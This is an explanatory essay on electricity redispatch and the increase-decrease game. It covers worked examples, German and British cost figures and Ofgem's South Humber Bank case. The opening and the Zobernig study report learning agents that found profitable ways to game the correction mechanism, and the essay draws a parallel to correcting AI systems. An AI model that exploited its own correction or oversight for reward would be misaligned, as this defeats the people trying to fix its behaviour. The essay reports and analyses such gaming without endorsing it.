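# How Learning Agents Exploit the Mechanisms That Correct Them: Evidence from Electricity Redispatch

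## How a grid operator corrects the electricity market

Redispatch is the change that an electricity grid operator makes to power plants' schedules after the market has closed, lowering output on one side of a bottleneck in the grid and raising it on the other. Operators need it because traders in most of Europe buy and sell electricity as if power could flow without limit within a country, and on many days the lines cannot carry what the traders have agreed. The operator and the rescheduled plants then settle payments for the changes.

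Redispatch is a correction mechanism, meaning a procedure that detects an unacceptable plan or behaviour and changes it, often paying or charging the party concerned. Some electricity companies have learned to make their plans worse to earn money from the correction, and programs trained only to maximise profit have found such strategies in simulated markets. Developers of AI systems also detect and correct unwanted behaviour, so redispatch has become interesting to people outside the electricity industry.

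### One day in one zone

Most physical electricity trade takes place the day before delivery, in an auction called the day-ahead market. The European version divides the map into bidding zones (Holmberg, 2024, *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it*). Each zone has one day-ahead price, and the auction does not account for bottlenecks inside it. Most countries form a single zone. Germany shares one with Luxembourg, while Denmark, Italy, Norway and Sweden each have two to six. Great Britain left the common European auction after Brexit but kept a similar design, with a single zone.

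Suppose a zone has a windy north and a south where most customers live, joined by a line that can carry 400 megawatts (MW). For one hour tomorrow, customers in the north want 200 megawatt-hours (MWh) and customers in the south want 800. Each plant offers its output at its fuel cost, and the auction accepts offers, starting with the cheapest, until it reaches 1,000 MWh. The most expensive accepted offer, €60 from gas plant A, sets the price for everyone.

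| Plant | Side | Fuel cost (€/MWh) | Day-ahead schedule (MWh) | After redispatch (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | North | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Coal plant | North | 40 | 300 | 100 |
| Gas plant A | South | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| Gas plant B | South | 90 | 0 | 200 |

The northern plants have sold 800 MWh and the north uses only 200, so 600 MW would flow south over a line built for 400. The operator tells the coal plant to produce 200 MWh less and gas plant B to start up and produce 200 MWh more. Customers still receive 1,000 MWh. The operator cuts coal rather than wind because cutting coal saves €40 of fuel per MWh and cutting wind saves none. The north is called export-constrained because it has more power than the lines can carry away, and the south is called import-constrained because it needs more than the lines can bring in.

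Germany is similar. Bundesverband WindEnergie's *Faktencheck Redispatch* (2026) attributes part of the cost of redispatch to gas plants in the south, which often have to step in at short notice and burn expensive fuel. The association represents the wind industry and has an interest in emphasizing gas, but the regulator's figures support its account. Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026) reports that operators increased output most at natural gas plants, by 4,143 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the year, compared with 3,144 GWh at hard coal plants. In Great Britain, the surplus is mostly Scottish wind power, while most customers are in England.

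### Who pays whom

Gas plant B increases its output and burns fuel it had not planned to burn, so the operator pays it. At €90 per MWh for 200 MWh, the payment is €18,000.

A plant that turns down usually pays the operator. The coal plant sold 300 MWh at €60 per MWh and will still collect €18,000 from its buyers, because they still get their electricity. Had it produced all 300 MWh, it would have spent €12,000 on fuel and kept €6,000. Now it produces 100 MWh and spends only €4,000, so without a payment to the operator it would keep €14,000, which is €8,000 more for producing less. It therefore pays the operator €40 per MWh, the fuel cost it has saved, to "buy back" the 200 MWh it still owes its buyers. This €8,000 payment leaves it with its original €6,000.

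The operator has paid out €18,000 and taken in €8,000. The €10,000 difference is the extra fuel cost of generating 200 MWh from gas at €90 per MWh instead of coal at €40, because the coal plant was on the wrong side of the congested line. Customers pay this through grid charges.

The coal plant sold at €60 and bought back at €40. In this example, the €20 difference only restores the profit it would have made by running. But an owner who never intended to run a plant could also profit by selling at €60 and buying back at €40. Shaping a day-ahead schedule to profit from the expected redispatch is called the increase-decrease game, or inc-dec game.

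A wind farm saves no fuel by stopping, and if it receives a subsidy for each MWh it generates, it loses that subsidy. It will therefore name a negative price, which means that the operator has to pay the wind farm to produce less instead of being paid by it. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, reports in its *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) that the average price for turning plants down was £7.54 per MWh in February 2026, so on balance the plants paid NESO. In March, with much more wind to curtail, the average was minus £7.99, and NESO paid the plants. Turning plants up cost an average of £144.94 per MWh that month. Reducing output by one MWh and replacing it elsewhere therefore cost roughly £153 at March's average prices, though these averages cover every kind of action NESO takes, including redispatch.

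German law reaches a similar result for wind and solar in a different way. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the network operator credits the missing electricity to the seller, who can then complete the sale and collect the market revenue. The operator also pays the "market premium", a subsidy that tops up the market price to a level fixed for each installation.

### Redispatch and balancing

Grid operators also have to keep total production equal to total consumption, roughly second by second. This is called balancing, and Holmberg distinguishes it strictly from redispatch. If the wind farm in the example delivers 450 MWh instead of the promised 500, somebody has to supply the missing 50. It hardly matters where that energy comes from as long as no line is full, so balancing energy has one price throughout a zone. Redispatch moves production from one place to another without changing the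 total. The value of a plant's help then depends on which side of the bottleneck the plant is on, so prices differ within the zone.

British terminology blurs the distinction between balancing and redispatch. NESO uses the Balancing Mechanism for both, and its published "balancing costs" include redispatch, listed under "thermal constraints" because overloaded lines overheat. NESO says in its *Electricity Markets Roadmap* (2026) that its role has grown beyond the "residual balancer" that the market rules intended.

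A grid operator can need more spare capacity even while it is paying generators to switch off. In *Britain's zombie exports cost £36m in four days*, Watts (2026) counted ten official warnings from NESO between 24 and 27 November 2026 that Britain might run short of electricity, all of which NESO later cancelled. Over the same days, NESO was paying Scottish wind farms to switch off. On the Thursday afternoon, it wanted another 2.79 gigawatts of spare capacity but could not count almost 6 gigawatts it already had, because the lines needed to carry that power were full.

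### Named prices or estimated costs

Operators have two ways of deciding what a plant should pay or receive. In market-based redispatch, participants name the price at which they will change their schedules. In Great Britain, generators submit "bids" to turn down and "offers" to turn up, and the operator, NESO, chooses among them. Sweden also uses market-based redispatch, and pays each plant the price it named. In cost-based redispatch, plants must take part, and payment is based on a regulated estimate of their costs. Germany uses this method for its conventional power plants, and *Analysis of a Capacity-Based Redispatch Mechanism* (Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues, 2024) reports that it predominates in Europe. The operator calculates the cost of a plant's electricity from the plant's efficiency and the prices of its fuel and emission certificates. It then pays the plants it turns up their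 operating costs, and ensures that those it turns down keep the profit they would have earned.

Under a cost-based rule with a correct estimate, the coal plant ends the day with €6,000 whether or not the operator moves it, so it has no reason to prefer either outcome. If the estimate were €5 per MWh too low, the plant could buy back 200 MWh for €7,000 and gain €1,000. Under a market-based rule, the plant proposes the buy-back price itself. It might propose €30 per MWh, and whether the operator accepts depends on how many other plants in the north could reduce their output instead.

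The cost-based method therefore looks safer, yet EU law makes market-based redispatch the default because it can include consumers and batteries, whose costs are hard for an operator to estimate. A factory, for example, could relieve the south by using less power at the right moment, and Ehrhart and colleagues expect that more such participants would increase competition and lower costs. But only the factory knows what an hour's electricity is worth to it, and that value changes from day to day, so an operator cannot work it out from fuel prices. Letting the factory name its own price solves this problem but also lets it plan ahead to exploit the mechanism. Economists have argued fiercely over which problem matters more, and the question is becoming more pressing as batteries and flexible demand replace gas and coal plants, whose costs an operator can estimate.

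### What the corrections cost

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, German grid operators took measures totalling 30,319 GWh in 2025, almost exactly as much as the year before. The provisional cost was €3,071 million, up about 4%. The volume includes both reductions (15,549 GWh) and increases, so a MWh moved from north to south can count twice. It also includes countertrading, in which an operator relieves a line between two zones by buying power in one and selling it in the other. Redispatch with conventional plants cost €1,176 million, and compensation for curtailed renewables cost €433 million. The largest share of the cost, about €1,359 million, paid for a reserve of power stations that the operators keep ready for redispatch.

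The newest figures are lower. Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026) reports a volume of 8,248 GWh for the first quarter and a cost of €784 million, 11% lower than a year earlier. Operators curtailed offshore wind farms a quarter less than in the first quarter of 2025, even though the farms generated far more, and the regulator attributes this partly to new lines. However, in a June 2026 forecast that Bundesnetzagentur (2026) published, the transmission companies expect the annual cost to rise to €4,580 million in 2027.

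NESO reports spending £1.82 billion on thermal constraints in Great Britain in 2025, up 23% in a year and 61% of all its balancing costs. About half of this bought replacement electricity, and 21% went on curtailing wind. NESO gives the volume as 14.37 terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand GWh each). *From Bottlenecks to Balance* (2026), a study by the consultancy LCP Delta that eleven energy-industry clients paid for, gives 12.5 TWh, based on NESO's daily data for the same year. The two agree on the cost, so cost is probably the better measure.

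Costs will be higher in 2026. NESO's constraint series had reached £1.383 billion by 8 August, according to *UK Wind Curtailment Costs Pass £1 Billion in 2026* (2026). *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total* (Young, 2026) reports a separate count by the supplier Octopus Energy, which put the cost of constraining wind farms at £1.51 billion by early October, already more than in all of 2025. NESO forecasts £3.9 billion for 2027, compared with £2.0 billion for the financial year 2025/26, according to *Grid lock* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026). That forecast deserves some scepticism, because NESO once projected £4.3 billion for 2025, more than twice the actual cost, as LCP Delta points out.

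Large single zones partly explain the need for redispatch. In 2022, the last year in Holmberg's comparison, redispatch and similar measures equalled 5.6% of electricity demand in Germany and 0.3% in Sweden, which has several zones. But the figure was also 0.3% in France, which is a single zone. Large zones cause problems when their wind farms and customers are at opposite ends. Smaller zones would let the first auction account for more of the grid's bottlenecks, and nodal pricing, which sets a separate price at each point of the grid, would let it account for nearly all of them. The British government has nevertheless decided to keep one national price.

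### A correction that traders can see coming

Bottlenecks of this sort keep coming back in the same places. LCP Delta found that the main boundaries in the Scottish Highlands were constrained for around 40% of all periods in 2025, and the one between Scotland and England for 31%. NESO even has a formula for the monthly cost of constraints, which it fitted to the three preceding years:

constraint cost (£ million) = −33.49 + 0.39 × day-ahead price (£/MWh) + 23.51 × wind output (TWh)

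In the formula, each additional TWh of wind in a month adds about £23.5 million. Together with a similar formula for other balancing costs, it gives £2,936 million for the year to March 2026, compared with an actual £3,093 million. Estimates for single months can be far off. For March, the two formulas give £281 million against an actual £373 million, mostly because an unusually large share of the wind blew in Scotland, behind transmission lines that were full. These estimates are not forecasts, because NESO enters wind and prices after the fact. Still, anyone in the market can get a decent wind forecast the day before, and the owner of a plant in the Highlands knows which side of the bottleneck it is on. On a windy day, such an owner can be fairly sure before the auction opens that a correction will follow, and in which direction.

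A computer program could learn the same thing without anyone explaining the grid to it. A learning agent is a program that adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The *state* is the information it has when it chooses; for a program that bids on behalf of a power plant, this might be tomorrow's wind forecast, the price of fuel and the past week's electricity prices. The *action* is what it chooses, here a quantity and a price to offer in the auction. The *reward* is a number it receives afterwards, such as the day's profit. A *policy* is the rule that determines the action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward over many days. If the profit includes money from redispatch, the agent gets the same reward for earning €1,000 by supplying customers as for earning €1,000 by creating a problem for the operator to solve. What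 happens when such an agent can foresee the correction and earn money from it?

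## The increase-decrease game, step by step

In the simplest case, which can be worked out by hand, every plant is too small to move a price. Redispatch is market-based, with one redispatch price on each side of the bottleneck. Plants that turn up all receive the price of the most expensive one the operator needs. Plants that turn down all pay the same buy-back price, which equals the fuel saving of the last plant the operator has to turn down.

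### A day of honest offers

The north has 600 MW of plants with a fuel cost of €20 per MWh and 400 MW at €60. The south has 400 MW at €50 and 800 MW at €80. All the customers are in the south, and they want 1,100 MW. The line between north and south can carry up to 500 MW. Each of these four blocks consists of many small plants with different owners.

If everyone offers at fuel cost, the auction accepts 600 MW at €20, 400 MW at €50 and a last 100 MW at €60, so the day-ahead price is €60. The north has then sold 700 MW, 200 MW more than the line can carry. The operator first turns down the 100 MW of €60 plants, because this saves the most on fuel, and then 100 MW of €20 plants, which sets the buy-back price at €20. In the south it turns up 200 MW of €80 plants. For the hour, it pays out €16,000 and takes in €4,000, a net cost of €12,000.

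Some plants have already profited, although nobody has tried to exploit the mechanism yet. The €60 plants that the auction accepted sold 100 MWh at €60, bought them back at €20 and kept €4,000 without burning any fuel. Another 300 MW of identical plants earned nothing, only because the auction happened not to accept them. If tomorrow looks the same, their owners will want their plants to be accepted too.

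### The same day with foresight

An owner whose plant burns €60 of fuel per MWh gets into the market by offering at €20 instead of €60. It would lose €40 on each MWh it sold at €20 and had to generate, but it expects the line to fill up and the operator to sell the energy back to it for €20 before it burns any fuel.

Suppose all the €60 plants do this while the southern plants keep bidding their costs. The auction takes 1,000 MW from the north and only 100 MW from the southern €50 plants, and the price drops to €50. The northern €60 plants still make €30 on each MWh they sell and buy back. In the south, the €50 plants that sold through the auction received €50, while plants with the same costs that the auction passed over received €80 from the operator. Since being passed over pays more, all the southern €50 plants bid €80 in the next day's auction. The auction still needs 100 MW from the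 south, where no plant will sell for less than €80, so €80 becomes the price for the whole zone.

The offers settle here because no owner can do better by changing only its own offer, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. A northern plant that stayed out of the auction would give up €60 per MWh, and a southern plant gets €80 in either market. The north has sold 1,000 MW over a line built for 500, so the operator has to shift 500 MW of generation from north to south. Each hour, it pays southern plants €40,000 and collects €10,000 from northern plants. The northern €60 plants make 400 × (€80 − €20) = €24,000 an hour without producing anything.

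| For one hour | Honest offers | Offers with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead price (€/MWh) | 60 | 80 |
| Northern sales in the auction (MW) | 700 | 1,000 |
| Redispatch (MW) | 200 | 500 |
| Operator's redispatch cost (€) | 12,000 | 30,000 |
| Profit of northern €20 plants (€) | 24,000 | 36,000 |
| Profit of northern €60 plants (€) | 4,000 | 24,000 |
| Profit of southern €50 plants (€) | 4,000 | 12,000 |
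| Profit of southern €80 plants (€) | 0 | 0 |
| Total fuel cost (€) | 46,000 | 46,000 |
| Total paid by customers (€) | 78,000 | 118,000 |

Physical output is the same in both columns: 500 MW from the €20 plants, 400 MW from the €50 plants and 200 MW from the €80 plants. The game still costs customers an extra €40,000. Only €18,000 of that appears in the redispatch bill. The other €22,000 comes from the higher auction price, so the operator's published costs leave out more than half of the damage.

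### One formula for both sides

The whole example fits into one equation. Let *P* be the day-ahead price, *R* the redispatch price on the plant's side of the bottleneck and *c* its fuel cost per MWh. The plant sells *s* MWh in the auction and ends up producing *q*. Its profit is

profit = P × s + R × (q − s) − c × q

If the plant produces less than it sold, *q − s* is negative and the middle term is what it pays to buy back the difference. Rearranging gives

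profit = (P − R) × s + (R − c) × q

The term on the right determines whether the plant runs. It should run if *R* is above its fuel cost, whatever it sold the day before, which is why foresight left physical output unchanged. The game comes from the term on the left, which determines how much the plant should sell in the auction and doesn't contain the fuel cost. If *P* is above *R*, as in the north, the plant should sell as much as it can in the auction, and it gains *P − R* on every MWh it sells but does not produce. If *P* is below *R*, as in the south on the honest day, the plant should sell nothing in the auction, and it gains *R − P* on every MWh it holds back and later sells to the operator.

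Zobernig, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *Strategisches Dilemma in lokalen Redispatch Märkten*, turn this into a bidding rule. A northern plant offers at the lower of its own cost and the expected redispatch price, and a southern plant offers at the higher. A study of the Italian market, *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (2022), describes the same two strategies and explains that they are possible because the amount of redispatch the operator needs from a plant depends on the offer its owner made the day before.

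Consumers can also play the game, with the signs reversed. A southern factory gains *R − P* on every unneeded MWh that it buys in the auction and then sells back to the operator. *Stochastic Mean Field Game for Strategic Bidding of Consumers* (2024) models a very large number of small consumers on a congested local network. When they could anticipate redispatch, more of them bought electricity for the hours in which they expected congestion, which made it worse and raised the grid operator's costs.

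The left-hand term is worth something only if *P* and *R* differ. Under a cost-based rule with a correct estimate, *R* equals each plant's own fuel cost, the formula reduces to (P − c) × s, and a small plant does best by offering honestly. The owner must also know before the auction closes which price will be higher. If the bottleneck were equally likely to appear in either direction, gains and losses would tend to cancel out. Finally, the owner must be free to choose *s*. If a plant could sell only what it was really going to produce, *s* would equal *q* and *R* would drop out of its profit.

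### No market power required

No plant in this derivation could influence *P* or *R*, so a producer can exploit redispatch without market power, meaning without being big enough, or facing little enough competition, to dictate a price. Many people had assumed otherwise, and Hirth and Schlecht are best known for this result. In *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* (2020), they built a graphical model of a single zone with a local redispatch market, solved it for the best bids and found the game under perfect competition. They blame the combination of an auction that ignores location with a second market that prices it. The Hertie School in Berlin, where Hirth teaches, presented an early version of the paper as a warning against a European Commission proposal to make redispatch markets obligatory.

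The theoretical point now has wide support. Cramton (2019) proposes a redispatch market in *Local Flexibility Market* but accepts that plants will underbid on one side of the bottleneck and overbid on the other, even without market power. The European energy regulators' association, CEER (2024), also concludes that an auction for whole zones followed by redispatch at individual points of the grid can easily create opportunities to play the game.

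Holmberg proves the result for a more general case, with customers on both sides of the line and an unlimited number of tiny, perfectly informed producers. The proof starts with redispatch and works back to the auction. In redispatch, a small producer can do no better than offer at its fuel cost, whatever it sold the day before. Final production is therefore always the cheapest that the line allows, and costs alone determine the two redispatch prices. In the example, these are the cost of the 500th MW in the north (€20) and of the 600th MW in the south (€80). Every producer can work out these prices in advance, so they determine what it will accept in the auction. Northern plants with costs above €20 offer at €20, and southern plants with costs below €80 offer at €80.

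Northern plants profit from the game only if they cannot supply the whole zone alone. In the example, they have 1,000 MW and customers want 1,100 MW, so a southern plant sets the price. With another 200 MW of plants, the north can meet all the demand. The price falls to €20, so *P* equals *R* for northern plants and their gain disappears. Southern plants sell nothing in the auction and wait for the operator to call them, a pattern known as off-and-then-on-again supply gaming. The operator now has to move 600 MW at a cost of €36,000, more than before. But customers pay only €22,000 in the auction, so their total falls from €118,000 to €58,000. A high redispatch bill is therefore a poor measure of how much anyone is exploiting the system, since the bill can rise while the northern plants' gain disappears and customers pay less overall.

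Under Holmberg's assumptions, €58,000 is also the total customers would pay if the auction had separate prices for north and south and customers received the revenue from the line. He concludes that every consumer in a zone where producers play the inc-dec game would gain from a switch to separate prices.

Holmberg's model assumes that plants can change their output instantly and at no cost, so the wasted schedules do no physical harm in the model. Real plants may need hours to start, so an operator has fewer to choose from shortly before delivery than the day before. Holmberg therefore expects large, unexpected corrections to waste money and raise the risk of rolling blackouts. He also assumes that no producer can sell more than its capacity. This limit is hard to enforce for wind and solar farms because their maximum output depends on the weather.

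### Where the next plant gets built

So far the plants' locations have been fixed. Suppose an investor now plans to build one more small plant, with a fuel cost of €60 per MWh. It would earn €20 per MWh by running in the south, but €60 per MWh by standing idle in the north. The investor therefore earns more by building in the north, even though the north already has too much power and the south has too little. Because the plant wouldn't run there, the investor could also save money by building one that barely works.

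Holmberg finds the same distortion more generally. Plants cheap enough to run on either side earn the same on both, while more expensive plants earn more on the side that already has a surplus, even if they never produce anything. Hirth and Schlecht also list perverse investment incentives among the consequences. If investors respond to these incentives, each new plant in the north adds to what the operator has to correct, and redispatch payments fund the plant.

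The amount of idle capacity also determines how much the game can increase redispatch in the short run. In the example, the volume rose by 150% because the northern plants could sell all of their 1,000 MW, including 400 MW that would otherwise have been idle. For Germany, Holmberg cites a 2019 estimate by Hirth and others that market-based redispatch would raise volumes by 300–700%. The range is very wide, and nobody has been able to check it because Germany never adopted market-based redispatch. An increase follows from the theory, but I would not rely on the estimate's size for budgeting.

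The German economy ministry kept cost-based redispatch despite the EU's preference for markets, and gave strategic behaviour as its main reason, according to *Strategisches Verhalten bei marktbasiertem Redispatch* (Palovic, Brandstätt and colleagues, 2022). The decision may not be final. The consultancy Neon, which co-wrote the advice against switching to markets, reports in *Congestion Management & System Operation* that it is helping two German grid operators prepare an auction for flexible demand. Neon still warns that market-based redispatch invites inc-dec gaming.

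### Betting on a bottleneck

Real owners do not know tomorrow's prices, so the game can lose money. At the stage of the example where the auction price is €50, a northern €60 plant that has sold in the auction gains €30 per MWh if the line fills up and the operator lets it buy back at €20. If the line does not fill, the plant may have to run, and it loses €10. The bet is profitable on average if the line fills more than 25% of the time. A southern €50 plant that holds back on the honest day gives up a sure €10 in the auction for a chance of €30 from the operator, so that chance must be better than one in three.

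These thresholds depend on invented prices, but they suggest that the game requires little certainty about congestion. LCP Delta found that the bottlenecks in the Scottish Highlands are congested around 40% of the time. That exceeds both thresholds, so an owner there would not need a weather forecast to profit from the game on average.

Gaming can leave the player worse off if prices are less favourable. *Risks and incentives for gaming in electricity redispatch markets* (Pechan, Brandstätt and colleagues) shows in a formal model that the expected profit can be negative, depending on the strength of competition. In a Dutch simulation in *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (van der Holst, Swarts and colleagues, 2025), gaming raised the player's own average costs by 16.4% on one of two days because day-ahead prices differed from the forecast. The grid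 operator's costs rose as well.

Zobernig and colleagues add competition among northern owners to the uncertainty. They start from the price collapse that follows when the north can supply everyone. Each northern owner earns most by selling everything it has, but if all of them do so, the day-ahead price falls to the northern redispatch price and nobody gains. To prevent this, some owner has to sell less, and each would prefer that another did. An investor thinking of building in the north has to account for this collapse, which in the example would take only 100 MW of added capacity.

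Zobernig and colleagues trained two learning agents to sell northern power under four levels of uncertainty. Together, the agents could profitably oversell at most 10 MW, at a margin of €30 per MWh. At every level of uncertainty, their combined offers reached more than 90% of what they would have offered with perfect coordination, and they split the profit almost evenly. When uncertainty was high, they bid more aggressively and overshot and crashed the price more often, so their profits varied more. The paper concludes that the game matters much less in the long run when there is uncertainty and rivalry, but does not rule out the risk.

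That conclusion seems fair for investors but too reassuring for everyone else. The two agents played the game despite the risk of a crash and learned to stop just short of one. Two sellers are also about the easiest number to coordinate, and forty might manage it less well. But a crash is possible only where the plants behind the bottleneck could supply the entire zone. In the original example they couldn't, even if they all sold their full capacity, so they had nothing to coordinate.

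*Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets* (Eicke, Hirth and colleagues, 2025) tests the uncertainty objection with a limited number of bidders who do not know their competitors' costs and may also be uncertain about the limits of the grid. Gaming remains rational, even when competition is strong. The paper then tries seven variations on the market's conditions and rules, and none of them eliminates the game entirely. Several of its authors had made the original case against redispatch markets, so they are not neutral. Still, the result answers the suspicion that the game depends on perfect information. Uncertainty makes the game profitable less often and reduces the profit, but an owner with a good forecast can play on the days when it is likely to make money.

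### Why so few documented cases?

Palovic and colleagues accept that the game is possible under competition but doubt that it does serious damage in practice. They reviewed experience in California, Britain, Denmark and several other European countries, and traced the problems mainly to local market power. They found proof of gaming without market power only in Britain, where it accounted for 15–29% of the extra cost that the regulator attributed to strategic behaviour. They did the work with EWE NETZ, a German grid company.

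In 1992, the British regulator reported that the Littlebrook power station had lowered its usual offer from £22 to £21 per MWh for three summer months. This was enough to get the station into the schedule when demand peaked, and the operator then paid it not to generate. Palovic and colleagues interpret this as inc-dec gaming, but they add that it worked only occasionally and that Littlebrook earned far more at other times, when the operator had no alternative to it.

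The border between Denmark and Germany is a better test, because conditions there looked ideal for the game. German and Danish regulators wanted more capacity open to trade than the German grid could handle, so the grid operators had to undo part of the trade on windy days. In 2017 the operators warned that traders could predict such days with high certainty. In 2018 they bought 1,114 GWh of corrections from market participants in western Denmark, and estimated that consumers had gamed only 30–50 GWh, less than 5% of the total. However, the estimate covers only consumers who bought too little in the auction. The operators apparently lacked the data to check the power plants.

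The evidence is also limited because gaming by small plants can be hard to detect. A plant that abuses market power offers at an outrageous price, which a regulator can notice. But once southern offers have pushed the day-ahead price to €80, the northern €60 plants can offer at their true cost of €60, win in the auction and collect the same €24,000. Palovic and colleagues concede that gaming without market power is harder to deal with, although they believe it is much rarer. The record they assembled shows that countries have run redispatch markets for years without the surge in volume that the German estimate predicts. But several of those countries also monitored bids and punished manipulation, so the record doesn't show how owners would behave without that oversight.

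Market power and the game also reinforce each other. A small northern plant has to accept the buy-back price, but an owner who controls most of the plants behind the bottleneck can push it down. If the buy-back price in the example fell from €20 to zero, the €60 plants would make €32,000 an hour instead of €24,000, still without producing anything.

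## When only one plant can solve the problem

A grid operator must relieve an overloaded line. If it cannot do so without a particular owner's plants, that owner has local market power and can set its own price. The inc-dec game can create this power where there was none.

In the earlier example, the zone's northern plants sell 1,000 MW over a 500 MW line at a day-ahead price of €80. Suppose one company owns all 400 MW of the €60 plants and 200 MW of the €20 plants, while many small owners share the remaining 400 MW of €20 plants. The operator now settles with each plant at the price that plant named, and the small owners still offer to buy back at €20.

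On the honest day, the operator had to turn down only 200 MW. The small owners could have covered all of it, so the company had no special power. When everyone plays the game by overselling, the operator has to turn down 500 MW. The small owners have only 400 MW between them, so the last 100 MW must come from the company.

If the company also buys back at €20, it earns €36,000 an hour, including €24,000 from the idle €60 plants. If it holds out for a better price, the operator cuts the small owners' output first and then cuts only 100 MW from the company. The company then has to run 300 MW of €60 plants that would otherwise sit idle, which costs it €12,000. Holding out is more profitable once the operator pays the company more than €100 for each MWh it doesn't produce. At €400, the company makes €66,000 an hour. The price is limited only by the cost of the operator's next-best option, which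 might be cutting off customers.

This also wastes fuel, which did not happen in the game without market power. Some of the €60 plants now run while €20 plants stand idle, and the fuel bill rises by €12,000 an hour.

An owner whose plant is indispensable also takes less risk. Systad, Eilertsen and colleagues argue in *A mathematical model of electricity markets including mitigating measures to inc-dec gaming* that the game is much less likely to fail when the market depends on the player's supply. High prices would normally attract competitors, but DECC, then Britain's energy ministry, explained in its *Impact Assessment of the Transmission Constraint Licence Condition (TCLC)* (2012) why few would enter the market. A newcomer would have to build a flexible power station or a new line, or find customers who can change their consumption at very short notice.

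### The boundary between Scotland and England

Britain merged the Scottish electricity market with that of England and Wales in 2005, and the lines between them became the country's most expensive bottleneck. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, later estimated that the prices plants in surplus areas charged for turning down had added £106–115 million to the cost of such bottlenecks in 2008/09. Another £19–36 million came from non-economic dispatch, its term for plants planning to run at a loss in a surplus area, or to stay idle in an area short of power when running would have been profitable. Holmberg treats the larger sum as the cost of market power and the smaller as the cost of inc-dec gaming, which would make market power three to six times as costly.

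The smaller figure is shaky because it depends heavily on the threshold used to calculate it. DECC describes a test in which Ofgem compared Scottish plants' schedules with wholesale prices and plant costs. For exports, the strict version of the test counted a plant only if it planned to run at a loss of more than £5 per MWh, while the loose version counted any loss. In the first half of 2008, 8% of the cost of Scottish export bottlenecks met the strict test and 15% met the loose one. Applied to the year's £238 million of constraint costs, these shares give £19 million and £36 million. The gap was much wider in 2007, when the shares were 1% and 43%.

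The estimate also misses plants that could have run at a profit, even if their owners sold the output only to be paid to stop. It may include innocent plants that maintenance or environmental restrictions forced to run at a loss. The plant data came from Scottish Power and Scottish & Southern Energy, the two companies that Ofgem had investigated for possible abuse of their position in Scotland, so the £19–36 million doesn't show that small plants without market power were playing the game. Palovic and colleagues' figure of 15–29% for such gaming appears to rest on the same estimate, and if so it has the same weakness.

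Ofgem closed its investigation of the two companies in January 2009 because it thought it was unlikely to prove an infringement of competition law. To prove one, it would have had to define the market in which a company was dominant, and the market behind a bottleneck can change from one half-hour to the next. Two companies may also have market power at the same time, which makes it hard to call either of them dominant.

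### A limit on the price of turning down

The government responded in 2012 by adding a rule to generators' licences, the transmission constraint licence condition. It forbids a generator to obtain an "excessive benefit" from reducing its output when the grid cannot carry the power. The original version also banned owners from creating or worsening a bottleneck by scheduling plants uneconomically, which is close to a ban on the inc-dec game. In 2017 Ofgem made the rule on excessive benefit permanent and dropped the scheduling ban, because a general law against market manipulation already covered such scheduling.

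Ofgem's *Transmission Constraint Licence Condition* (2024), the current guidance, defines a plant's benefit from turning down as excessive if its profit is significantly greater than it would have been without the bottleneck. Ofgem takes the costs that the plant saves, such as fuel and emission certificates, subtracts the costs of turning down, such as extra wear or a lost subsidy, and then works out how much profit the owner has added. It sets no fixed maximum, but looks at what similar plants earn where no bottleneck affects them, at the plant's own prices in other periods, and at the owner's internal profit targets. It usually examines prices over a year or more, to avoid giving too much weight to a short period.

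An owner cannot defend a bid simply by pointing to the most expensive bid that the operator accepted elsewhere, or by arguing that it charges the same price whether or not there is a bottleneck. An owner can break the rule without knowing that a bottleneck exists, and even if the operator rejects its bid. Ofgem doesn't have to prove dominance, which was the main obstacle in 2009, and it can impose a penalty of up to 10% of turnover.

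The rule covers only reductions in output. In the example, it would restrain the company in the north, but an equally indispensable company in the south could charge what it liked to increase output. Ofgem defends this distinction by arguing that the northern plant's own schedule helps to cause the problem, while high payments to a plant that relieves it may attract competitors. That makes sense where competitors can enter, but for the reasons DECC gave, they may take years to do so.

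### South Humber Bank

In the best-documented case under this rule, the problem was the plant's size. South Humber Bank is a gas-fired power station in North East Lincolnshire with a capacity of about 1,350 MW. If a fault had suddenly cut it off, the grid's frequency could have fallen so quickly that small generators elsewhere would have disconnected to protect themselves, making the shortage worse. Such disconnections had contributed to the blackout of 9 August 2019, which affected over a million customers. The operator managed the risk by limiting South Humber Bank's output, since turning down another plant would not have reduced it.

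Until October 2019, the station's owner, EP SHB, usually paid the operator for the fuel it saved by turning down, as other gas plants do. Ofgem's *Notice of decision to impose a financial penalty* (2023) describes how EP SHB then began to offer reductions at £0, so it kept the whole saving. It also began to run the station overnight and in the middle of the day, which gave the operator more output to remove. By May 2021, the operator had accepted 2.9 TWh of reductions from the station, more than from any other generator in the country. It accepted 2.5 TWh of these to manage the risk of a sudden disconnection.

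Ofgem estimated the excess gain at £19.43 million. It took the station's costs and savings from turning down, added the profit margin of gas plants that were not routinely behind a constraint, and compared the result with what EP SHB had charged. Spread over 2.5 TWh, the excess is only about £8 per MWh, and other gas plants sometimes bid £0 as well. A regulator looking for extreme prices could easily have missed the excess, because the gain came from the large volume.

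EP SHB said it had not known that a constraint was the reason for the reductions. Ofgem accepted that this was possible and found no evidence that the company had meant to break the rule, although it thought the published data should have made the reason clear. According to the evidence Ofgem collected, the owner based the price on its own floor of £0 and its view of the most expensive bid the operator would accept. A seller can therefore exploit its indispensability without knowing what problem it is solving, just by noticing which prices keep being accepted.

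The company paid £23.63 million, made up of its estimated gain and a £6 million penalty that was cut by 30% because it settled early. This looks like a weak deterrent because, leaving aside legal costs and reputation, a company facing the same payment would profit on average if its chance of being caught was below 82%. A deliberate breach would probably cost more, since Ofgem considered this one less serious because it was unintentional.

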